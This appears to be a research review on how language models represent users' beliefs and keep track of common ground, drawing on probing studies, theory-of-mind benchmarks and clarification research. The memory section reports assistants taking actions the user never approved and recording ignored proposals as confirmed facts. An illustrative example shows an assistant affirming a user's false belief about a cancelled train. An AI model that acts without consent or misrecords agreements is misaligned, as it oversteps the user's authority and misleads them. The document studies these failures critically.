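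The network contradicts itself from one article to the next, so it doesn't hold either set of beliefs itself and can only imitate authors who do. Andreas finds similar effects in networks trained on real text. One network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews contained a single neuron that indicated with 92 per cent accuracy whether a review was positive, and researchers could make the network write praise or complaints by fixing that neuron's value. Andreas describes such findings as narrow representations useful for specific tasks, not general representations of belief.

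### A model of the user

The user writes part of a conversation, so we might expect a chatbot to represent the user too. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for such a representation in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chat model from Meta. They had language models write thousands of conversations in which the user had a particular age, gender, level of education or socioeconomic status. They then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that estimate a property from a network's activations (the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text). On new conversations, the best probes identified the user's category 94 to 98 per cent of the time.

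These probes read the model's activations after the researchers had added "I think the age of this user is", or the equivalent for another trait. The added words might have prompted the model to make a guess it would not otherwise have made. But probes trained on the end of the user's own message did almost as well, at 91 to 96 per cent.

Chen and colleagues also shifted the chatbot's activations along the direction a probe had identified, to test whether its answers would change. They asked 30 questions for each trait, and GPT-4 matched the answers to the right kind of user in at least 93 per cent of cases. In one case, the shift changed what the chatbot presented as fact. Asked about getting to Hawaii, it first suggested both direct and connecting flights, but after the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it replied that there were no direct flights.

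The evidence comes from artificial conversations, whose users may fit their categories more neatly than real people do. It is also about lasting traits, like the parameters in Wu and Cai's partner model, rather than what a user believes about a particular train.

### Reading and changing a character's belief

Most studies of belief inside language models use characters in short stories. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) includes a story about a barista called Noor, who fills a pitcher with oat milk, which a coworker then swaps for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. Zhu and colleagues gave Mistral-7B-Instruct the story followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk". They trained probes to predict whether the statement was true and whether Noor believed it.

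The probes worked on individual *attention heads*, which move information from one position in the text to another. Probes on many heads detected whether the statement was true. Most probes did no better than chance at detecting what Noor believed, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80 per cent accurate.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the model used this information by pushing its activations towards the pattern for "Noor believes this, but it is false" while the model answered questions about the stories. They did the same with another small model, DeepSeek-7B.

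| Correct answers about the character's belief | Character sees the change | Character misses it | Both versions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B with the intervention | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B with the intervention | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Pushing the activations in random directions made little difference, so the effect depended on the direction. Mistral became much better at telling the two versions apart. DeepSeek mostly became more likely to attribute false beliefs, which improved its answers when the character had missed the change but worsened them when the character had seen it. The share of stories it got right in both versions hardly changed.

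### How one model retrieves a belief

Probes can show that information is present without explaining how the model uses it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the process in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The model reaches "coffee" as follows:

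1. It gives each character, object and drink an *ordering ID*, which records whether it came first or second in the story. Carla, the cup and the coffee all came second.
2. It copies the IDs of the character and the object to the position of the drink. The word "coffee" is now labelled, in effect, "second character, second object".
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their IDs to the final position in the text, where it will produce its answer.
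4. It uses those IDs to look back for the drink with the matching label, and retrieves that drink's own ID, "second drink".
5. It uses this ID to look back again and retrieves the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues tested the last two steps with another story, in which Carla goes first and fills the cup with tea. They copied the activations at the final position from this story into the original one. Copying after layer 56 made the model answer "tea", because it had already retrieved the word by then. Copying between layers 34 and 52 made it answer "beer", which is wrong in both stories. The copied activations evidently represented "the first drink", which is beer in the original story. This result would be hard to explain if the model simply associated Carla with a particular word.

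So far the task requires only a record of who filled what. Belief matters more in stories where Bob can also observe Carla's actions. The model then performs another lookback to the sentence about who can see whom, and uses the result to add to the beliefs it attributes to Bob. The researchers are less certain exactly what it retrieves in this step.

They found the same mechanism in two other models, one much larger. However, they ran the experiments on 80 stories for which the model already answered the questions correctly, so the results explain how it succeeds with simple stories but not why it fails with others.

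Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, study a case where belief and fact conflict: "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." In models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, they found a part of the activations that controls which colour the model reports, and it works the same way whether the question is about Anna's belief or the real colour. An intervention trained on belief questions was 87 to 95 per cent as effective on reality questions.

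A different component, at the end of the question, selects between Anna's belief and reality. When the researchers copied in this component from a sentence about someone's belief about a different object of a different colour, the model switched to the colour Anna believed the cup to be, never the colour in the copied sentence. When they removed the component from OLMo-2-7B, the model's accuracy on questions about belief fell from 96 per cent to zero.

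Hand-built systems like Allen's kept the user's beliefs in a separate store, whereas these language models seem to represent believed and actual colours in the same format and select between them when a question requires it. But the experiments used only a few sentence templates, and the text always stated the actual colour.

### False-belief tests and their shortcuts

Psychologists call the ability to track other people's mental states *theory of mind*, and they often test it with stories about false beliefs. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the debate over what these tests show about language models. For a 2024 study by Michal Kosinski, a research assistant wrote 40 new stories so that the models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do.

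The psychologist Tomer Ullman showed that such results could be fragile. In one classic test, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the character could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed many such tests in their original form but still attributed a false belief to the character after a change like this.

A model can also do well through a simple bias. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) used stories in which someone says something tactless because they don't know a crucial fact. LLaMA2-70B got a perfect score when asked whether the speaker had known the fact. But the right answer was always "no", so a model that attributed ignorance to everyone would have done equally well. The researchers therefore wrote new stories, some of which implied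 that the speaker *did* know, and concluded that LLaMA2's apparent superiority was probably due to such a bias.

Researchers have answered the objection partly by designing tests that models cannot pass by using known shortcuts. Steele and colleagues randomise the order of the two colours, so that a model cannot succeed by repeating the last one mentioned. They found that without such precautions, when the text mentioned only one colour, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 94 per cent on questions about what one person thinks another believes. With two colours, it scored 28 per cent.

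Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. In 192 short passages, a character leaves an object somewhere and another person moves it, with or without the character present. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the two locations. Only 14 models responded reliably to what the character had seen. The best were right 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 82.7 per cent for people. Larger models generally did better, but even the largest were small by current standards.

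Stronger models do much better on such stories. In an experiment published in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models estimated the probability that a character would look in each of several containers. People who know where the object is tend to overestimate the chance that the character will look there, a bias known as the curse of knowledge. GPT-5 assigned nearly 100 per cent to the place where the character wrongly believed the object was, whether or not the story revealed its true location. The older GPT-4o gave that place only 43 per cent when the true location was unknown, and about 77 per cent when it was known. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, are more resistant to changes like Ullman's.

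Longer conversations are harder for models. In the FANToM test, people join and leave a group chat, and the model has to work out who knows what. The strictest score requires a correct answer to every question about the same piece of information, whatever the format. When the test came out in 2023, GPT-4 scored 12.3. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, which reran the test on newer models, reports 67.4 for GPT-5.5 and more than 60 for Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Humans scored 87.5.

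In one error, Opus 4.8 treated a man who had joined late as if he had heard an earlier story about volunteering in Ecuador. ViewGen's default would lead to the same mistake. GPT-5.5 sometimes made the opposite error and did not credit people with knowing something unless they had explicitly said they knew it.

The comparison with people is approximate. The rerun used a fifth of the original questions and had a small language model grade the answers, while the human score dates from 2023. Some of the expected answers are also questionable. In one conversation, Collin greets Nina as "Elena", the name of someone who had heard about his family's New Year tradition earlier. The model answered that Collin thinks Nina knows about the tradition, which seems reasonable, but the test marked it wrong.

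### Acknowledging a belief that is false

A user may tell a model what they believe. *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.7, Llama 3.3, Gemini 2 Flash and DeepSeek R1, on 13,000 questions. In one task, the user says "I believe that p" and asks "Do I believe that p?" The correct answer is yes, even if p is false.

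When asked about the user's own beliefs, GPT-4o was right 98.2 per cent of the time if the belief was true but 64.4 per cent if it was false. DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90 to 14.4 per cent. The models did much better on other people's false beliefs. Those released since May 2024 averaged 95 per cent on questions about the false beliefs of a third person, such as Mary, compared with 62.6 per cent for the user's own. So they could generally represent a false belief, but often answered wrongly when it was the user's.

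In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) argue that the models were answering whether p is true instead of the question they were asked. They tested ten open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families with 18 ways of expressing a belief. On average, accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones when the user said "I believe", and 50 points lower with "I vaguely remember".

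With "I seriously doubt", the pattern reversed, and the models did 14 to 15 points better when the claim was false. A model that checks the facts would produce this reversal. If the claim is true, there is no factual reason to doubt it, so the model wrongly answers that the user doesn't doubt it.

Nguyen and Salim then added an instruction about fact-checking to the question. For four common expressions such as "I believe" and "I think", accuracy on false claims changed as follows:

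| Instruction | Accuracy on false claims |
|---|---|
| None | 48.3% |
| The model must check the facts | 37.2% |
| The model may check the facts | 56.8% |
| The model must not check the facts | 80.7% |

Most of the failures therefore came from how the models interpreted the task, not from an inability to track the belief. The researchers also reduced the attention that models paid to the claim while answering. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on false claims from 59 to 71 per cent and barely affected the model's ability to judge whether claims were true. The change had little or no consistent effect in the other nine models. The researchers did not test the leading closed models.

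It is also strange to ask "Do I believe that p?" right after saying that you believe p, and a person might take the question as a request for a second opinion. If Ana says "I believe the 9:10 runs" and it doesn't, a helpful assistant should correct her, but it should still treat the belief as hers, because it explains why she is about to leave for the station. Nguyen and Salim warn that an instruction not to check facts could also suppress corrections that users need.

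### From answers to actions

A model may answer questions about beliefs correctly without using those beliefs for anything else. In Zhu and colleagues' results for older models, when characters had false beliefs, GPT-3.5 identified the belief 69 per cent of the time but predicted the character's next action correctly only 19 per cent of the time. For GPT-4, the figures were 98 and 81 per cent.

In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues object that benchmarks do not test whether a language model has a causal model of how mental states lead to behaviour. They conclude from their own tests that GPT-4o lacks core features of such a causal model.

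Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, test whether a model can use actions to give characters particular beliefs. For example, the model may have to make a character believe that an object is in a room when it has been moved elsewhere. The model can move objects and send characters in and out of rooms, but it cannot talk to them. In this example, it has to make sure the character sees the object in the first room and is absent when the object is moved. Each of the 600 tasks has a matching version in which the model reads a story and answers questions about the same beliefs.

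Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success on false-belief tasks were about an eighth as high when it had to act as when it had to answer questions. GPT-5 did about equally well at both. It completed around 80 per cent of the action tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform the 40 human participants, who used a drag-and-drop interface instead of text. But its performance varied more than theirs when the setting of the same problem changed, for example from a hotel to a hospital.

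The gap between answering and acting was large for some capable models, but it is not inevitable. These tasks leave out the assistant's most important action in Ana's case, telling her something she doesn't know.

### Held by the other or shared with them

The experiments test whether a model represents what someone else believes, but not whether it represents a belief as *shared*. If Betty emails Fred and Barney to say she is coming, each man will believe it whether she emails them together or separately. A model could therefore correctly say what each man believes without distinguishing the two cases.

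Zhu and colleagues' probes can detect when Noor's belief matches the facts in the story, but a belief can match the facts without being shared. Some studies include nested beliefs: Slater and colleagues set goals such as making one person believe that another believes something, and Steele and colleagues have preliminary results on how a model represents such beliefs. But one person can know what another knows without the two of them sharing that knowledge, as Ann and Bob's troubles with the cinema listings show. In Prakash and colleagues' stories, a character called Bob may be able to observe Carla, but the model never has to work out whether Carla knows this.

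In the example of Ana's trip, the evidence mainly concerns the assistant's record that she believes the 9:10 runs, not its record that the two of them share knowledge of her meeting time. To look for the second record, researchers could compare two conversations in which Ana and the assistant both know the time, but only one conversation makes it clear to each that the other knows. A probe might find a difference merely because the wording differs, so the researchers would also have to change the activations it identified and see whether the assistant stopped saying "the meeting" and started telling Ana when it was.

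## Whether language models keep track of common ground in conversation

A model can represent what someone believes without acting on it, as the gap between answering and acting showed. For a user, what matters is how the model behaves over several turns. A model that keeps track of common ground should:

- ask when it is unsure what the user means;
- confirm its understanding when a mistake would be costly;
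- correct a false assumption before building on it;
- tell the user when something they are doing together has failed, as Cohen and Levesque's theory requires; and
- avoid treating something as agreed when the user never agreed to it.

A model also has to be selective about which requests it questions, because one that questioned every request would be tiresome to use. Researchers seem to have studied questions and unfounded assumptions much more than whether models report failure.

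### How often models ask

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compares how often GPT-3.5 and people ask clarification or follow-up questions, or simply acknowledge what the other person has said. The researchers took 300 conversations in which one person taught English, gave emotional support or asked for a donation. At each of that person's turns, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the next message.

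On average, the model's messages were 77.5 per cent less likely to do any of these things. In one lesson, a student says that being leader of the class is like being president or mayor, and the teacher checks: "Oh, like a head girl?" GPT-3.5 replied that this was great to hear and a big responsibility. The figures for emotional support were:

| Share of messages | Human supporters | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
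| Follow-up question | 28% | 11% |
| Acknowledgement only | 13% | 1% |
| Clarification question | 3% | 0% |

A reply can differ from the human one without being worse, since people agreed only moderately on when a supporter should do these things, with a mean kappa of about 0.38. But GPT-3.5 agreed with them even less, with an average kappa of 0.11 or less for each kind of message.

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examined real conversations with OpenAI models, including Bing Chat. The models asked for clarification in 2 per cent of their turns, while users clarified something in 6 per cent of theirs. Users asked roughly 16 times as many follow-up questions as the models. In 45 per cent of their turns, the models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for.

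Users talking to language models corrected a misunderstanding in 18 per cent of their turns, compared with 3 per cent in a dataset where a person played the assistant. The tasks in the two kinds of data differ, which may explain some of the gap. Problems also tended to recur. In one set of logs, 12 per cent of conversations had a problem at the first opportunity, but after one problem the chance of another was 30 per cent.

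Shaikh and colleagues turned the logs into a test called RIFTS, with 1,740 opening requests. Some requests, such as "I need to remove a heart", need a clarification question, some need a follow-up question and some need neither. Models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 23 per cent accuracy, which is worse than choosing at random. They were right on 96 per cent of the requests that needed no question, but on only 2 per cent of those that needed one.

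A small Llama model reached 54 per cent when a second program predicted which requests would cause trouble and added an instruction to ask. But a program of the same kind had selected the test items and determined the right answers, so some of the improvement came from how the test was made. Its predictions were also only moderately good (0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is chance), so some of the answers the test treated as right are doubtful.

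All these models are now old, and coding agents ask more questions. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that on complex tasks its agent Claude Code pauses to ask questions more often than people interrupt it. That doesn't show that it asks the right questions. *CONTRA* (2026), which tests agents built on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models, reports that methods that let the model decide whether to ask often fail to ask necessary questions.

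### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Suppose Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes. He will need five hours to have 60. Now suppose a user asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then gives the numbers one message at a time. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will get three hours.

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 tasks in this way, including programming, database queries and school mathematics. They tested 15 models in more than 200,000 conversations with a simulated user. On average, scores were 39 per cent lower than when the model received the whole task at once. Listing all the pieces in one message lowered scores by only about 5 per cent, so the rewording was not the main cause of the drop. In a smaller experiment with two models, even splitting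 the task over two messages lowered scores.

The models' consistency fell more than their ability. When Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times, the score near the top of the range fell by 16 per cent, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. The models tended to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely on their own earlier answers. Long replies made this worse, because a model could confuse its own assumptions with the user's requirements. This is a basic failure to keep track of common ground, since the user never proposed or accepted those assumptions.

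The simulated user would have supplied the relevant piece if the model had asked for it. The scoring was also generous, because a model got credit for its best answer at any point in the conversation (Laban et al., 2026).

Newer models do somewhat better. When Laban's team repeated the tests on models from GPT-5 onward, the average loss shrank from 39 to 33 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10 to 20 per cent on Python tasks. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that look up documents before answering and found at least one that kept nearly all of its single-message performance.

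One might expect a reminder to fix the problem. Laban and colleagues tried two kinds on four of the tasks, with these results for GPT-4o:

| How GPT-4o received the task | Average score |
|---|---|
| In one complete message | 93.0 |
| In pieces | 59.1 |
| In pieces, with each message repeating the earlier ones | 65.3 |
| In pieces, with a final message repeating everything | 76.6 |

The final message contained everything GPT-4o needed, but the model did much worse than it would have if the conversation had started there, apparently because its earlier wrong answers still influenced it. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with users who revise or withdraw requests. The mean score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the amount of outdated information in the dialogues increased. Giving models the correct final version of the request helped, but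 they still did worse than when the whole request came in a single message.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues instead that models are capable enough but misread what users intend. It adds a separate "mediator" to rewrite the user's messages as explicit instructions before they reach the main model, which significantly reduces the loss. The two explanations are compatible, because a model can keep a poor record of what the user wants and can also, even with a good record, fail to set aside what no longer applies.

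These experiments rely on artificial dialogues, but models' scores also drop in real ones. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses patients' actual follow-up questions, and GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 by the second follow-up. The model may have lost track of the conversation, or the follow-up questions may have been harder to answer, and the study can't distinguish between the two. *FronTalk* (2026) compares the same work done in one turn and in several. On one measure of building web pages, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 76.1 in a single turn and at most 47.8 over several. Most models, including some that were strong at the time, forgot earlier requests.

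### Building on a false assumption

A model can also accept too much from the user. Ana says "I'll take the 9:10, then", and the model, which has already found that the train is cancelled, replies "Great, that gets you to Leeds in time for your meeting." The model correctly treats the meeting time as common ground, but it does the same with Ana's belief that the 9:10 is running, so she now has what looks like independent confirmation of that belief.

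Ana's message *presupposes* that the train runs, meaning that she takes this for granted without stating it. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested models on queries about health, science and general knowledge that presupposed something false. Reasoning models failed to challenge 26 to 42 per cent of the false presuppositions. They were only 2 to 11 per cent more accurate than non-reasoning models, and how strongly the user expressed the assumption still affected them.

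*FPCO-Dialog* (2026) puts false premises into the fourth to tenth turns of conversations about images. At the fourth turn, the small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 0.91 for correcting false premises about what something was, but 0.24 for those about where it was. By the fifth turn, the scores had fallen to 0.84 and 0.11. The low scores for location may partly reflect poor vision, because a model that misjudges where something is can miss a false premise about its location.

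### What memory records as agreed

Many assistants now keep a memory of earlier conversations. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, imagine an assistant that offers to decline all future cold sales pitches. The user either accepts the offer or ignores it and talks about something else. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it if the user accepted the offer, and otherwise ask the user.

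The researchers built 160 scenarios of this kind into histories of 18 sessions. Their main measure is *sensitivity*. For N pairs of histories, with $G_i$ the history in which the user accepted the proposal and $I_i$ the one in which the user ignored it,

$$\text{Sens} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s(G_i)\, s(I_i),$$

where s is 1 if the assistant does the right thing and 0 if it does not. An assistant gets credit only if it is right both times, so one that always acts or always asks scores zero.

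Across four small, fast models and four memory systems, the highest sensitivity was 0.23. Sensitivity was also low, between 0.03 and 0.14, when models could read the complete history, so the memory systems were not the only problem. With the complete history, the models were also 23 to 44 percentage points more likely to take an action if an assistant had proposed it and been ignored than if nobody had proposed it. They evidently gave a suggestion some authority merely because an assistant had made it.

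Acting without permission accounts for only part of the low scores. With one memory system, the model Qwen3.8-Flash carried out 26 per cent of the ignored proposals but got only 13 per cent of the pairs right, so many of its errors must have been of other kinds, such as asking again about something the user had already accepted.

Memory can make an unfounded assumption permanent. Chen and colleagues also tested two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. When these agents stored a proposal that the user had ignored, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user 86 to 100 per cent of the time. In later sessions, these records don't show that the ideas came from the assistant.

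Real conversations are less clear than these scenarios. In a large collection of chat logs, users gave no response to 24 per cent of assistants' proposals and accepted another 41 per cent only implicitly. The agents behaved similarly either way. Traum's distinction between understanding and accepting is hard to apply to such cases.

Few tests cover whether language models keep track of common ground. Of the 34 benchmarks that Chen and colleagues reviewed, six cover grounding within a conversation and none covers it across conversations. Annotated corpora could help researchers directly check a model's record of what the speakers share. *Illusion of Alignment* (2026), a paper on hidden disagreement between people who work together, cites a 2023 corpus of spoken conversations annotated for common ground, and TRACE, a system that tracks common ground in real time during a shared task.

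### Why models presume

Developers usually train a chatbot first to predict text, then on examples of instructions with good replies, and then on pairs of replies in which one is marked as better. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues repeated these stages with an open model, Mistral 7B, and tested it at intervals. Training on instructions made no consistent difference to how well the model's questions and acknowledgements matched those of human supporters. Training on pairs of replies made the match steadily worse, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.89.

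The preference data may explain this, since only 13.8 per cent of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4 per cent of the rejected ones. That dataset was synthetic, so it doesn't directly show what people prefer. But the researchers also examined models trained on human preferences, and those models also asked fewer questions and gave fewer acknowledgements after the training.

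Wu, Galley and colleagues (*CollabLLM*, 2025) blame training that rewards one reply at a time. A question such as "What tone would you like?" doesn't immediately give the user anything, so it looks worse than a finished draft. Its benefit comes at least a turn later, when the draft needs fewer corrections.

Instructing a model to ask more questions does not teach it when to ask them. When Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to clarify and follow up, the share of its messages containing a follow-up question rose from 11 to 42 per cent, well above the 28 per cent for people. The timing of its clarification questions agreed with that of people's slightly less than chance would predict.

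### Rewarding the whole conversation

CollabLLM's remedy is to judge each reply by the conversation it leads to. Let g be the user's goal, $t_{1:j}$ the conversation up to and including the model's reply $m_j$, and $t^f$ a possible continuation. The reward for the reply is

$$\text{MR}(m_j) = \mathbb{E}_{t^f}\big[R^*(t_{1:j} \cup t^f \mid g)\big].$$

The system runs the next few turns several times, with another language model simulating the user, and averages the scores of the resulting conversations. The score R* combines a reward for success at the task, a penalty for length and a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was. A question can therefore earn a high reward if it leads to a better result.

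Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in this way and compared it with the same model given an instruction to ask questions:

| Task with a simulated user | Instructed to ask | Trained on whole conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a document (similarity to the target text) | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Writing code (pass rate) | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Difficult mathematics (accuracy) | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The average relative gain is 18.5 per cent, although the absolute gains are small. A language model rated the trained model's conversations 46 per cent more interactive, but this was expected because the training rewarded a rating of this kind. The study in which 201 people wrote documents with an AI assistant is more informative. Those who had the trained model were 17.6 per cent more satisfied and took 10.4 per cent less time.

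Other researchers train or build agents to choose their questions. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent that asked a question in response to 86 per cent of vague instructions and correctly judged whether to ask in 84 per cent of all cases. *CONTRA* has a coding agent write programs based on different possible answers to a question, then checks whether the programs behave differently. If they don't, the agent doesn't need to ask. *SWE-Clar* (2026) gives coding agents a simulated client with incomplete requirements. It scores what the agent has learned from the client separately from whether its software works, to show whether the agent failed to ask or failed to use the answer.

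Schlangen's group tests models with dialogue games, using a framework called clembench. Two models might play Taboo, where one describes a word without using certain related words and the other guesses it. A program checks that they follow the rules and keeps score. *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation* (2025) presents such games as an alternative to fixed test questions, which involve no interaction, and to user rankings, which offer little control. A model can lose points by breaking the rules or by playing badly, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that it tracks common ground poorly.

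Models can also train on the games, as in the LM Playschool Challenge, described in *Acquire, Repair, Preserve* (2026). The final evaluation includes 360 rounds of unfamiliar kinds of game, and good results on those would suggest that a model has learned something about interaction in general. But a model that plays well with another model may still misunderstand people. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) had people solve a puzzle with an AI. The study reproduced established findings about how people work together, but also found clear differences when one partner was an AI.

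### A ledger of what the user accepted

Developers can add an explicit record, like those in the hand-built systems, to a language model without retraining it. Chen and colleagues' Grounding Layer keeps a ledger that records, for each arrangement, who proposed it, whether the user accepted it, where it applies and which words in the conversation are the evidence. Before the agent does anything consequential, such as sending a message, a fixed set of rules checks the ledger. Another check searches the original dialogue for proposals or changes the ledger may have missed.

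| Model and what it could consult | Sensitivity without the layer | Sensitivity with it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Flash, complete history | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, complete history | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-Flash, LangMem memory | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, LangMem memory | 0.21 | 0.51 |

With LangMem, unauthorised actions fell from 30 to 9 per cent for DeepSeek and from 44 to 8 per cent for Qwen. Some of the benefit comes from the rules rather than the ledger. A control version had the same rules and access to the original dialogue, but no ledger. With a different memory system, the ledger raised DeepSeek's sensitivity from 0.27 to 0.44 compared with this control, but made no significant difference for Qwen.

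Another experiment suggests that the models mainly lacked a clear statement of what the user had accepted. When DeepSeek was given only the proposals, letting it reason before acting raised its sensitivity from 0.04 to 0.07. When it was also told whether the user had accepted each one, its sensitivity was 0.43 without reasoning and 0.73 with it. Even at 0.73, it got more than a quarter of the pairs wrong. The scenarios also involve either clear acceptance or none, so a ledger would have more trouble with the implicit acceptance common in real conversations.

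### Whether users want the questions

One objection is that users may prefer a good guess to a question. Answering a question takes effort, and if the task is small, correcting a wrong guess may take less. The preference data fit this view, but they come from people or models who judged individual replies without having to finish the task. CollabLLM's users had to finish their tasks, and they were more satisfied with the assistant that asked questions.

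Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested the effect of questions more directly. They gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing earbuds or having a smart lock installed. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences, and this half were more satisfied and felt better understood. However, for the other half, the assistant chose between the possible preferences at random, so a good guess might have done as well as asking.

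The questions also made people less careful. Those who had answered them spent an average of 55 seconds reading each reply and accepted 60 per cent of the replies unchanged, compared with 81 seconds and 46 per cent for the others. Some of this was justified, since the replies now fitted their preferences. But two of the three replies broke a requirement that the person had seen in writing, and people accepted 52 per cent of these faulty replies when they had answered questions, compared with 39 per cent when they had not.

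People were especially likely to miss an error close to what the assistant had asked about. For example, the assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install the lock personally, then respect the answer but recommend a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the limit was one week. People accepted 60 per cent of replies with such errors, compared with 43 per cent when the error was in a part of the decision the assistant had not asked about. They seem to have taken a question about installation as evidence that the assistant had understood the deadline too.

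## Whether a person and an AI system can share an intention

Ana might tell a friend, "We're trying to find a later train", where "we" means her and her assistant. Taken literally, the sentence attributes a shared intention to a person and a computer program. There is a short argument that it must be false:

1. Two parties share an intention only if each of them has intentions.
2. Present AI systems have no intentions.
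3. So nobody shares an intention with a present AI system.

*Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, takes this position. It holds that current systems do not form we-intentions, have no normative commitments, cannot take part in genuine common knowledge, and at most create a "functional illusion" of cooperation. It cites an article for these claims that was written in 2004, long before large language models. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

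### Whether each party needs intentions

The first premise follows from Bratman's account, in which a shared intention consists largely of individuals' intentions. It also fits Searle's account, since a we-intention with an imaginary companion is not shared.

Gilbert's theory fits less neatly. *Joint Action*, by Butterfill, quotes her view that people who share an intention need not have any personal intention that contributes to it. But on her theory each must openly express readiness to be jointly committed, and it is hard to see how something with no intentions at all could do this sincerely. The first premise therefore seems safe, and most of the dispute is about the second.

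### Intention as a role in planning

On a functional account, an intention is whatever plays a certain role in an agent's planning. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) describes this role, following Bratman as well as Cohen and Levesque. An intention gives the agent a problem to solve, rules out conflicting intentions, and leads the agent to track whether its attempts succeed. The agent must believe that the goal is possible, but need not intend every side effect it expects.

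Suppose Ana asks the assistant to book a train that reaches Leeds before 14:00. It searches the timetable, turns down a request to keep her morning free for a call, and tries again when the payment fails. It expects the booking to use up her last discount voucher. If the booking doesn't use the voucher, the assistant doesn't look for another way to use it, so using the voucher would have been only a side effect.

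An assistant that reliably behaved like this would have an intention on the functional account, even if it stored the goal only in the text of the conversation. But models have often been unreliable over several turns, forgetting earlier requests or acting on outdated ones, so their goals lack some of the stability that Bratman expects of plans. This does not by itself rule out intentions, since forgetful people have them too.

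The account is also easy to satisfy. Eva, the hand-built system that keeps a goal until it believes the goal has been achieved, would qualify. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to look for a stricter account.

### Intention as the best interpretation of behaviour

If a person wrote the answers that language models write, we would assume that they wanted to be helpful and believed that their words would help. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) asks whether the same goes for the models. One way to decide is *interpretationism*, which Lederman and Mahowald (2024) define as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by the hypothesis that it does. They emphasise that even very simple creatures could qualify.

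The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed speaking of the "quasi-beliefs" of language models, which avoids hard questions about what goes on inside them. But such states can look too easy to attribute. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that ELIZA, a chatbot Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s, could then be said to "quasi-desire" to know more about its user. ELIZA used simple patterns to turn what people typed into follow-up questions.

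But that hypothesis explains ELIZA's behaviour badly, because someone who wanted to know more would use the answers. Attributing an intention works better for Ana's assistant. If we assume it is trying to get her to Leeds by 14:00, we can predict which trains it will look up and what it will do if the first one is full.

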